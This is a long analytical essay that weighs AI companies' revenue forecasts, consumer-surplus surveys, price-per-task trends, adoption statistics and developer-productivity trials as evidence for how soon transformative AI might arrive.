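OpenAI has repeatedly raised its forecasts for later years. In September 2024 it expected revenue of $100 billion in 2029, and by April 2025 it had raised that to $125 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion in 2029*. Months later it expected to reach $100 billion in 2028. Sam Altman hinted that this might happen in 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*), but the company's projection for that year was about $62 billion. *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) repeats a similar figure but labels it unverified. To reach that figure, OpenAI would have to triple its revenue next year, after two months without growth.

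Even the latest forecast is far below what short timelines require. OpenAI's revenue would grow about 1.8x a year to go from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, whereas growing 3x a year would bring it to $2.9 trillion by 2030. OpenAI expects $840 billion in total over the five years, which is more than steady growth would produce, so it must expect growth to start faster and then slow.

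A proponent can reply that OpenAI has underestimated its revenue before. If revenue in 2030 were five times the forecast, matching the largest miss in the table, it would be $1.75 trillion, less than a tenth of Erdil's $20 trillion threshold for remote work. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the fivefold miss took only a year and errors in growth compound. If OpenAI underestimated its annual growth as badly for four years as it did for 2023 and 2024, its revenue would reach about $4.8 trillion. That would require repeated surprises on the scale of ChatGPT's launch.

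The forecasts that developers made in early 2026 for the next year or two are already out of date. OpenAI forecast $62 billion for 2027 and Anthropic $55 billion, a total of $117 billion, but the two would earn $131 billion if their sales stayed at their October 2026 level. A forecaster who needs a figure for 2027 should start from current sales and allow a much wider margin above the central estimate than below it, although OpenAI's revenue fell short the last time it missed a forecast.

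## Estimating the value behind the revenue

A dollar of AI revenue can come with ten dollars of benefit to the customer or with almost none. A forecaster who infers capability from revenue needs some idea of that ratio and of whether it is changing. Economists distinguish four kinds of value:

- Private value is the most a buyer would pay for a product.
- Consumer surplus is private value minus the price.
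- Value added, which GDP counts, is sales minus purchases from other companies.
- Social value is the benefit to users minus the cost of supplying the product, plus or minus any effects on other people.

Suppose a user would pay up to $100 a month for a chatbot, the subscription costs $20, and the developer pays a cloud company $30 to serve her:

| Measure | Calculation | Monthly amount |
|---|---|---|
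| Private value | | $100 |
| Revenue | | $20 |
| Consumer surplus | $100 − $20 | $80 |
| Developer's profit | $20 − $30 | −$10 |
| Developer's value added | $20 − $30 | −$10 |
| Social value, if nobody else is affected | $100 − $30 | $70 |

Revenue from the first user is a fifth of the private value, and the developer loses money on a service that is well worth its cost. A second user, who would pay at most $25, also subscribes for $20 and costs $30 to serve. His surplus is $5, the developer again loses $10, and the service costs $5 more than it is worth to him. The developer's accounts look the same for both customers, so its revenue and losses can't show which kind it mostly has.

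### Value that earns no revenue

More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, so apart from a little advertising, OpenAI's revenue doesn't include the value they get from it. Having so many free users also makes revenue sensitive to business decisions. If OpenAI tightened its free limits and the paying share rose from 8.5% to 17%, subscription revenue would roughly double without any change in the models.

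Developers' own use of AI brings in no revenue either. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. This is probably the most important gap in the revenue figures as evidence about short timelines, because AI that speeds up AI research could make transformative AI arrive sooner. A developer that moved chips from customers to its own researchers would report lower revenue, but its models might improve faster.

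Google and Microsoft also put AI into their existing search and office software. Some of the benefit may show up as higher advertising sales or fewer cancelled subscriptions, but outsiders cannot separate it from the rest of those businesses' revenue.

Competition passes much of the remaining value to buyers. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win market share. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century, which suggests that most of the value of a successful technology goes to its users. His estimate concerns returns rather than revenue, so multiplying AI revenue by 33 would not give a valid estimate of AI's total value.

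### What people would accept to give up AI

Economists can estimate some of the missing value by asking people how much money they would want to go without a product. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) explores this method for digital goods, many of which are free.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied it to chatbots. In March 2026 they surveyed 1,908 American users, in a sample that matched the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked whether each person would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. Each person saw only one of seven possible sums, chosen at random. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

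Share who would refuse an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + (p / m)^β)

Here m is the median, the offer that half of users would accept, and β sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The area under the curve up to $500 gives a mean of $124.50 a month. Multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year.

The same team has made several estimates for the United States:

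| Date | Mean per user, monthly | Median per user, monthly | Consumer surplus, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | $0.52 (December) | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98.00 | $3.39 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly below March | | $183 billion |

The first total comes from a newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), and the last comes from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The median for July 2025 is uncertain because the paper also gives it as $2.27.

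A small group of users accounts for most of the estimated surplus. Half of users would give up AI for $11.48 a month or less, so together they contribute less than 5% of the total. Another 12% refused even $500. Counting each of them at $500 accounts for $60 of the mean, or almost half. The surplus would be about $255 billion if they each wanted $1,000, and about $89 billion if AI was worth nothing to them and they had all refused on principle or misread the question.

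Asking people what they would accept has other weaknesses. Nobody had to give up anything, and people tend to demand more for losing something they have than they would pay to get it. Respondents came from an online panel and may be keener on technology than most Americans. Nearly half of them used AI for work, and they had to imagine giving it up while their colleagues kept it. Some of the money they wanted may therefore have been compensation for falling behind others, which is a loss to them but not to society as a whole.

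The estimate may also be too low. Respondents may have forgotten about AI built into search engines and other products, and going without AI for a year could be more than 12 times as bad as going without it for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any remaining bias probably affects every survey in the series, so the changes between surveys are more reliable than the estimated levels.

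Even with these uncertainties, the surplus looks much larger than what consumers pay. The American surplus in July 2025 was eight times the $14.2 billion that the paper cites as an estimate of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. This ratio is close to Greenblatt's assumption that each dollar of AI revenue corresponds to $10 of GDP, but it supports that assumption only weakly, because consumer surplus is not part of GDP and most of the developers' recent growth has come from businesses.

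Consumer surplus has also grown far more slowly than revenue. It rose 58% in the year to July 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate grew almost sixfold between August 2025 and August 2026. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so all of the growth in that period came from new users. Perhaps existing users valued AI as much as before and newcomers valued it less. Extrapolating consumer surplus would give much later dates than extrapolating revenue. A proponent can fairly reply that these surveys mostly miss what coding agents are worth to firms, and coding is where the models seem to have improved most.

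### Price per token and price per task

If AI gets cheaper, constant revenue means that customers are getting more work done. How much more depends on how fast prices are falling, and researchers disagree about that. Developers usually set a price per token, but customers care about what it costs to finish a task:

Price per task = price per token × tokens used per task

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 10,000 tokens for a task, so the task costs 10 cents. A new model costs $2 per million tokens but reasons at length, using 100,000 tokens for the same task. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the price of the task has doubled to 20 cents.

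Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by calculating what it cost to run whole benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering. They multiplied the tokens each model used by its prices between April 2024 and November 2025, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. The cost fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. The fall also varied with difficulty. On the science benchmark, it was 31-fold a year for scores in the highest band and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

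They attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. But the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer. On the science benchmark, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline using an index like those that statisticians use for computers. The index covers models across the whole range of capability and estimates how the list price per token changes at a fixed level of capability. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Tracking each model's own price would have shown a fall of only about 7% a year, because developers mostly keep the prices of old models unchanged and release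 a better model at a similar price. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

The rate is sensitive to which benchmarks are used to build the capability scale. When Zhu left out six benchmarks that may have leaked into models' training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but two of the three methods of handling measurement error gave a much slower decline in price.

An August 2026 version of the paper reported a faster decline in token prices, about 52% a year, and a result for the price per task. In November, Zhu withdrew the task result and traced the faster decline to a change of data source in the last month. The revised data do not establish whether the price per task rose or fell. Two of the paper's three series rise and one falls, and the margins of error for all three include no change. The series rely on token counts measured only once, in the summer of 2026, so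 they cannot show whether a model's token use changed.

These results conflict less than they seem. A 40% annual fall is a 1.7-fold drop, far less than the 5-fold to 10-fold drop that Gundlach and colleagues found, or the 13-fold drop that Epoch AI reported in September 2026. But the larger figures track the lowest price for reaching a given score, while Zhu's index gives every listed model equal weight, including those that few people buy. A customer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model will see prices fall much faster than the index. Zhu's data on tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest at some level of performance, so they cannot be used to refute its estimate.

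Estimates of how much work AI does depend heavily on which of these rates is used. If revenue grows fivefold in a year and prices fall 1.7-fold, customers are buying about 8 times as much work of a given quality. If prices fall 10-fold, they are buying 50 times as much. However, buying 50 times as much work of last year's quality would be a sign of diffusion, and would not show that the best models could do anything new.

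Redwood Research argues that the best models cost more per task than earlier ones because they complete longer tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person. It estimates that current models do tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this percentage has not increased as models have improved. Redwood therefore disagrees with people who conclude from the rising cost of the best models that automation will soon become unaffordable.

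Employers now pay $20 trillion a year for remote work. If AI did all of it at 3% of that price, it would bring in only $600 billion a year, less than five times the developers' present run rate. Even a 90% price cut would leave far more, $2 trillion a year. However, employers would also have to pay for failed attempts.

### Revenue without matching value

Some customers pay for AI before they know whether it is useful. A hospital that tests three assistants and keeps one has paid for all three. Managers may also order staff to use AI, or judge them by how much they use it. Hindustan Times describes a short-lived craze for "tokenmaxxing" in early 2026, in which using more tokens became a goal in itself. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter even as companies were limiting their engineers' use of AI. This suggests waste was a minor part of its sales, although many firms had probably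 only begun to cut back.

Contracts can also keep money coming in after customers lose interest. Some of Anthropic's large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount over one or more years, according to The Indian Express (2026). But most of its revenue comes from usage fees, which many customers can cut at any time.

Other sales mostly replace an older product. If a firm cancels a $40 transcription service and buys an AI version for $50, AI revenue rises by $50, but the purchase shows only that the firm expects the AI version to be worth at least $10 more than the old service.

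AI can also be worth its price to each buyer while adding little for society. Suppose two builders each spend $1,000 on AI to improve their bids for the same contract. Each has good reason to pay, because a builder without AI would lose to one who used it. But if the better bids do not change what gets built or what it costs, the builders have spent $2,000 and each has the same chance of winning as before.

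### Serving costs, training costs and accounting charges

If developers charge less than their product costs, customers may be buying AI that they would not pay for at its full price. The third-quarter results for 2026 seem to show this problem at OpenAI and hardly at all at Anthropic:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result under accounting rules | not public | −$567 million |
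| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | about +$1.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | about 11% |

News reports often compare OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss with Anthropic's $567 million loss, but only OpenAI's figure is adjusted. Companies choose what to leave out of adjusted figures, and usually exclude the shares they give to employees. The closest equivalent for Anthropic is an adjusted margin of about 11%, which Zvi cites from a Bloomberg report published before the final accounts. On that basis, Anthropic made a profit, and the gap between the companies is wider than the news reports suggest.

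An AI company can make money on each sale and still report an operating loss, because its operating costs include developing future models. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. That left 85 cents, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing took another 19 cents in 2026, and computing power for training, research and internal use took at least 36. At most 30 cents remained for staff and everything else. Those costs were slightly higher than that, so Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million.

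Customers therefore paid far more than it cost to serve them, and enough to also cover the computing power for research. However, Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing costs between serving customers and research, and some heavy users on flat-rate subscriptions could cost more to serve than they pay, even if the average customer does not. Training is also a recurring expense. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so it could not stop training for long without losing customers or lowering its prices.

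OpenAI's costs are less clear. Stan reports that it spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. The remaining $9 billion or so was less than its revenue of $13.1 billion. This suggests that OpenAI's customers also paid enough to cover the cost of serving them, and that its loss came mainly from research and winning new users. However, some of the cost of serving free users may be counted under sales and marketing. To cover all its costs in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would have needed to charge about 2.1 times as much without losing any customers.

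Net losses are even less useful for judging prices. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but Hindustan Times reports that $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash. The same charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. OpenAI recorded charges of roughly $40 billion below its operating loss in 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains them the same way. These charges grew because investors expected more from the companies, so they don't show whether customers pay enough.

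### Effects on an inference about capability

A bias that matters for estimating economic value may not matter for judging what models can do. The two builders may have gained nothing overall, but the AI really did improve their bids. The table gives the likely mistake if a forecaster treats revenue as a measure of capability:

| Cause | Revenue compared with value | Likely mistake about capability |
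|---|---|---|
| Free use | Too low | Underestimating how useful models are, or treating a tighter free limit as progress |
| Competition and falling prices | Too low | Missing progress that all developers make at once |
| Developers' own use | Too low | Missing AI's contribution to AI research |
| Experiments, mandates and waste | Too high | Treating enthusiasm as evidence that models work |
| Prices below full cost | Too high for customers who would leave at a higher price | Treating investors' subsidies as demand |
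| Replacing older software | Too high | Counting work that software could already do |
| Gains at rivals' expense | Too high for society | Little or none |

As with errors in reported revenue, a bias distorts the growth rate if it changes over time, though a constant bias barely moves a forecast date. Suppose waste had risen from 10% of the developers' combined revenue at the start of 2026 to 30% by the end of October. Useful spending would then have grown at an annual pace of 4.3x, compared with 5.9x for all revenue. Falling prices could have had the opposite effect, since they hold revenue down even when customers get more from AI. Nobody has measured the wasteful share over time, so forecasters cannot yet correct the growth rate for it.

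## Measuring how widely and how heavily AI is used

Revenue can grow because more people use AI, because more of them pay, or because each customer uses it for more work. Adoption figures can help to separate these causes, but news reports use the word "adoption" for four different quantities:

- people who have ever tried AI
- regular users, who have used it within a recent period such as the past week
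- paying users
- the share of work that people do with AI

An accountant who asks ChatGPT one question every Monday is a regular user, even though AI has barely changed her job. Many people who report using AI at work use it less than once a week. According to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 30% of Americans who use AI at work had not used it in the past week, and only 24% had used it every day.

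### ChatGPT's users and subscribers

OpenAI reports how many people use ChatGPT at least once a week. The table shows these figures alongside the number of paying users, as collected in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The first two counts of paying users are press estimates.

| Date | Weekly users | Paying users | Paying share |
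|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | | |
| December 2024 | 300 million | about 15.5 million | 5% |
| Mid-2025 | about 700 million | about 35 million | 5% |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | over 59 million | about 7% |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 100 million | 8.5% |

The 8.5% comes from OpenAI's November investor presentation, as described by PYMNTS. The latest count of paying users, 100 million, includes seats that employers buy for their staff, but some headlines leave those seats out. In February, CIOL's *ChatGPT Passes 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Base Grows* (2026) gave 50 million subscribers, which omits about 9 million business users. The paying base grew by about 70% in nine months, but comparing 50 million with 100 million suggests that it doubled.

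ChatGPT's weekly users grew 3.2x between October 2024 and October 2025, from 250 million to 800 million, but only 1.5x in the following year. Roughly six billion people use the internet, and even at the slower pace ChatGPT would reach all of them in about four years. User growth therefore cannot keep revenue tripling every year into the 2030s.

OpenAI's revenue has grown faster than its user numbers, and the spread of subscriptions could account for most of that revenue growth. Quarterly revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The number of paying users also nearly tripled between mid-2025 and November 2026, if the press estimate for mid-2025 is about right. At Anthropic, by contrast, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

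### What the Census Bureau asks firms

The main source on AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys a different group every two weeks, so it surveys each firm every 12 weeks. About 20,000 firms reply in each two-week round.

From September 2023, the Census Bureau's survey asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by autumn 2025. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company might not know how to answer this question, and that a firm using AI only in its finance or sales department could truthfully say no. In November 2025 the bureau began asking whether a firm had used AI "in any of its business functions", and the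 share jumped to 17%.

Little had changed inside the firms during those weeks, so the two series cannot be joined. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of firms using AI on the new question rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026, or about 1.5x a year. Comparing the latest figure with the old question's 10% would give growth of 2.5x in a year. Over the full three years, joining the series gives growth of 6.6x, while multiplying the growth within each series gives 3.8x.

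Even the new question may miss many users. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares it with a European survey that asks about eight specific AI technologies. European firms were on average five times as likely to use AI for some purpose as to use it in production. If the same relationship held in the United States, the old figure of 10% would imply that about 45% of firms used AI for some purpose, compared with the 17% that the new question found. The relationship may differ in the United States, but listing specific technologies probably reminds some respondents of AI they would otherwise forget.

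### Why other counts of firms are higher

Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of jobs, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). If all of these firms used AI and no others did, measured adoption would be about 1% in a survey that counted firms equally and 56% in one that weighted them by employment.

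Large firms use AI more than smaller ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the Census data up to October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

Allen compares the Census Bureau's finding that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 with a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which firms employing 78% of workers used it. The Census Bureau's own data suggest that most of this gap does not come from the difference in who was sampled, although Allen thinks it probably does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a special supplement to the Census survey, puts adoption at 18% of firms and 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points. Much of the rest must come from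 other differences, such as the wording of the question or who answers it. Allen mentions that senior leaders may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

Payment records don't depend on what people choose to report. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and invoices, publishes an index of how many of its customers pay for AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarizes the result for September 2026 as more than half of all businesses, but the index covers only Ramp's customers. Firms that choose a young financial technology company are probably keener on new software than most. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* explains that the index also gives a firm with one $20 subscription the same weight as a firm that spends millions.

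The index is more useful for tracking changes. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 34.4% in April 2026 to 43.8% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The increase was about three percentage points a month until July, then a third of a point in August. Anthropic's run rate still rose 9% in August and September combined. If Ramp's customers are typical, most of that growth came from firms that were already paying.

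Surveys of selected groups, such as business owners who have sought out training, can give even higher figures. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 15% of the owners surveyed had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that 73% of those using AI relied on free tools or paid less than $100 a month.

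| Source | Firms covered | What counts as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | US firms of all sizes | AI in producing goods or services | about 10%, autumn 2025 |
| Census Bureau, new question | US firms of all sizes | AI in any business function | 24.6%, early autumn 2026 |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | US firms of all sizes | AI in any business function | 32%, winter 2025–26 |
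| Atlanta Fed, weighted by employment | US firms, answered by executives | Any AI | 78%, November 2025 |
| Ramp | Its own customers | Any payment for AI | over 50%, September 2026 |
| McKinsey | Firms with revenue above $1 billion | Scaling up AI agents | 40%, August 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs | Graduates of its programme | Any AI | 86%, August 2026 |

McKinsey's question is the strictest in the table because it counts only firms that are expanding their use of agents, not those that just pay for a chatbot. But its 40% figure covers only very large companies, so it is weak evidence about the millions of small ones.

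Anthropic's customer counts measure heavy spending. The number spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express. More than 1,900 of them spent at least $1 million, and around 250 spent at least $10 million. These 11,900 customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue, but even if all of them were American, they would be about one in 500 of the roughly six million US firms with employees.

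Anthropic's number of large customers grew about 12.5x, but the 11,000 added may include existing customers that increased their spending. For example, a customer that spent $12,000 in the earlier year would have crossed the $100,000 threshold by spending nine times as much. Growth in such a count combines firms that have just adopted AI with firms that use much more of it than before, and the existing users may well be the larger group.

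### How much of the working week

Surveys of workers come closest to measuring the share of work done with AI. The longest consistent series comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter since August 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, shows higher use outside work, at 54.8% of adults.

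The figures become much smaller as the question moves from whether people use AI to how much they use it:

| Measure, US workers | Share | Date and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at all | 50% | February 2026, Gallup |
| Use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | Second quarter of 2026, Bick and colleagues |
| Used it for work in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026, Bick and colleagues |
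| Use AI at work every day | 13% | February 2026, Gallup |
| Share of all work hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026, Bick and colleagues |

The Gallup results appear in TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*, and the figures for weekly use and hours in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

Survey estimates of the share of workers who use AI differ. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, cites a study involving Gallup in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly, well below the 39.2% above. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one in four workers in a Federal Reserve household survey used generative AI on the job in October 2025. Bick and colleagues found 41% a month later. An online panel may attract people who are comfortable with technology, which would raise the estimated level of use but affect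 the trend much less.

The share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a little under two years, growing about 1.3x a year. Most of the rise came from new users. The number of weekly users grew by 39%, while the AI-assisted hours per user grew by only about 10%. In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2% of workers had used AI in the past week, so AI assisted about 14.5% of these users' hours (4.1% divided by 28.2%), or 5.8 hours of a 40-hour week. By mid-2026, it assisted 16% of weekly users' hours, or 6.4 hours.

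At that pace, AI would assist half of all work hours by around 2034. Assisting with an hour of work is also much less than doing it. If a lawyer spends an hour rewriting a contract with Claude's help, that hour counts as assisted, but the firm still needs the lawyer.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026, while assisted hours in the United States grew only about 1.5-fold over a similar period. If the rest of the world followed the American pattern, the developers' revenue per assisted hour rose about tenfold. This is partly because some users began to pay, and probably also because agents now do much of the paid work unattended. An engineer who leaves three agents running overnight may spend a lot on tokens without adding any assisted hours to the survey. Hours of use therefore understate how much work AI does, and the error grows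 as people delegate more.

### Widespread but shallow use

The same economists, with Tyler Schumacher, also studied AI use in particular tasks. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to a government database, and asked which ones they performed and which ones AI regularly helped with (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Equitable Growth, 2026).

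In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but at least half used it in only 40% of occupations. Adoption was lower for individual tasks. Fewer than 3% of tasks had an adoption rate above 50%, and the highest rate was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients.

AI use has gone furthest in coding. Around 80% of computer programmers and 85.4% of information security analysts had adopted it. If every remaining programmer did too, the number of programmers using it would rise by only a quarter. The much larger increase in spending on coding tools must therefore come mainly from programmers using them more heavily and from people in other jobs who have started to write software.

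It is harder to establish how much work programmers delegate to AI. The best-known figures come from AI companies, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Anthropic's engineers have unusually good access to its models and strong reasons to use them, so their habits are a poor guide to those of a typical software team. Outside the technology industry, agents are still uncommon. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of the small businesses that used AI had agents, and 19% had AI coding tools.

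### Comparison with the personal computer and the internet

Proponents of short timelines often point out that generative AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. About 20% of American adults used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first one in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. By August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT launched, 55% of working-age adults used generative AI, and by May 2026, 62% did.

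*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer, but that when use at home was included, it had spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet.

AI's first users had to buy much less than the first users of the personal computer or the internet. IBM's computer cost more than $1,500 in 1981, and a household that wanted the internet in 1995 needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. Someone who wanted to try ChatGPT in 2022 already had a phone and a connection, and paid nothing. Much of AI's lead in adoption may be due to the computers and networks that people had already bought. AI has spread at work as fast as the personal computer did, but that is also less impressive because employers did not have to buy a machine for every desk.

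Counting only people who pay would make the comparison fairer. If American adults who use AI were as likely to pay for it as ChatGPT's users worldwide, about 5% of American adults would be paying. The true share is probably higher, because Americans are richer than the average user and some pay for other products. But many early computer users didn't pay either, because their employers or schools bought the machines.

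The comparison also depends on the starting date. Hobbyists could buy personal computers several years before IBM sold one, and programmers could use OpenAI's GPT-3 more than two years before ChatGPT. Starting from those earlier products would make adoption of both technologies look slower and reduce AI's lead by an amount that depends on which product one considers the first.

### What adoption shows about capability

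Rapid consumer adoption shows that AI is useful, cheap and easy to try, but it is weak evidence of how close AI is to transforming the economy. A messaging app can reach a billion users without being able to do anyone's job. ChatGPT attracted its first 100 million weekly users with models far weaker than today's, and its user numbers grew more slowly in the year to autumn 2026 than in the year before, although the models kept improving.

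Slow adoption by firms is similarly weak evidence for long timelines. Some early papers took the low Census figures as a sign that AI was spreading slowly through businesses, but researchers at the St. Louis Fed conclude that the gap between firms' and workers' reported use was mostly an effect of the question's wording. Even on the new question, about three quarters of firms do not use AI. The models may not be good enough for most businesses, in which case transformative AI may be far away. Firms may also need time to learn what the models can already do, as they did with earlier technologies.

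The task data offer some support for ordinary delay. People who do the same task can mostly use the same models, yet some use AI for it and most do not, so the models' abilities cannot be the only limit. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks. This may be because keen users started earlier, but it is also what one would expect if learning to use AI takes effort. Rules and the consequences of mistakes also matter. Medical secretaries, who handle private records, used AI at a rate of 16.8%, whereas a common method of rating jobs by their suitability for AI predicted 61%.

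Firms also seem to be getting better at judging where AI will help. TechInformed describes research comparing how many firms expected to use AI with how many later did. Adoption at first fell short of expectations, then exceeded them, and roughly matched them by late 2025. The researchers thought this pattern was consistent with firms' judgment improving, but they wanted a longer record to be sure.

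Slow adoption still matters for a forecast of transformative AI. If firms took 20 years to reorganize around a very capable model, transformative AI would arrive long after the model did. A proponent of short timelines can answer that a better model would shorten the delay. Today a manager has to work out which tasks to give Claude, write the instructions and check the results. An AI that could do a remote employee's whole job could take over much of that work, and adopting it might be no harder than hiring a person.

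Repeated surveys could help show whether workers' use of AI is limited by the time they take to learn it or by what the models can do. If experienced workers kept finding new tasks for an unchanged model, the time needed to learn would be the main obstacle. If their use levelled off after a few months and rose again only when a better model came out, the model's abilities would be limiting their use.

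## Checking adoption against productivity

Productivity is output per hour of work. If customers' gains from AI were growing as fast as their spending on it, productivity should be rising wherever people use AI heavily. Researchers have looked for such gains in individual tasks, company output, profits, pay and national statistics. They have found large gains in writing code, much smaller ones in finished software, and hardly any yet in the economy as a whole.

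### Single tasks

Randomized trials give the cleanest evidence because they assign AI use at random. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

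Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. People can therefore be wrong even about whether AI sped them up, which is a reason for caution about the 4x uplift that Anthropic's employees reported.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three earlier field experiments, covering 4,867 developers, and found that those with an AI tool that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which may partly explain why the experienced developers in METR's study did not gain.

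METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and its results are harder to interpret. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The AI Futures Project correctly converts these figures to an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x (1/0.96 and 1/0.82). But the ends of that range are the central estimates for the two groups, and the uncertainty around each is much wider. METR's confidence intervals are equivalent to 0.92x to 1.61x for the returning developers and 0.92x to 1.18x for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

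METR believes the true speedup is probably higher, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

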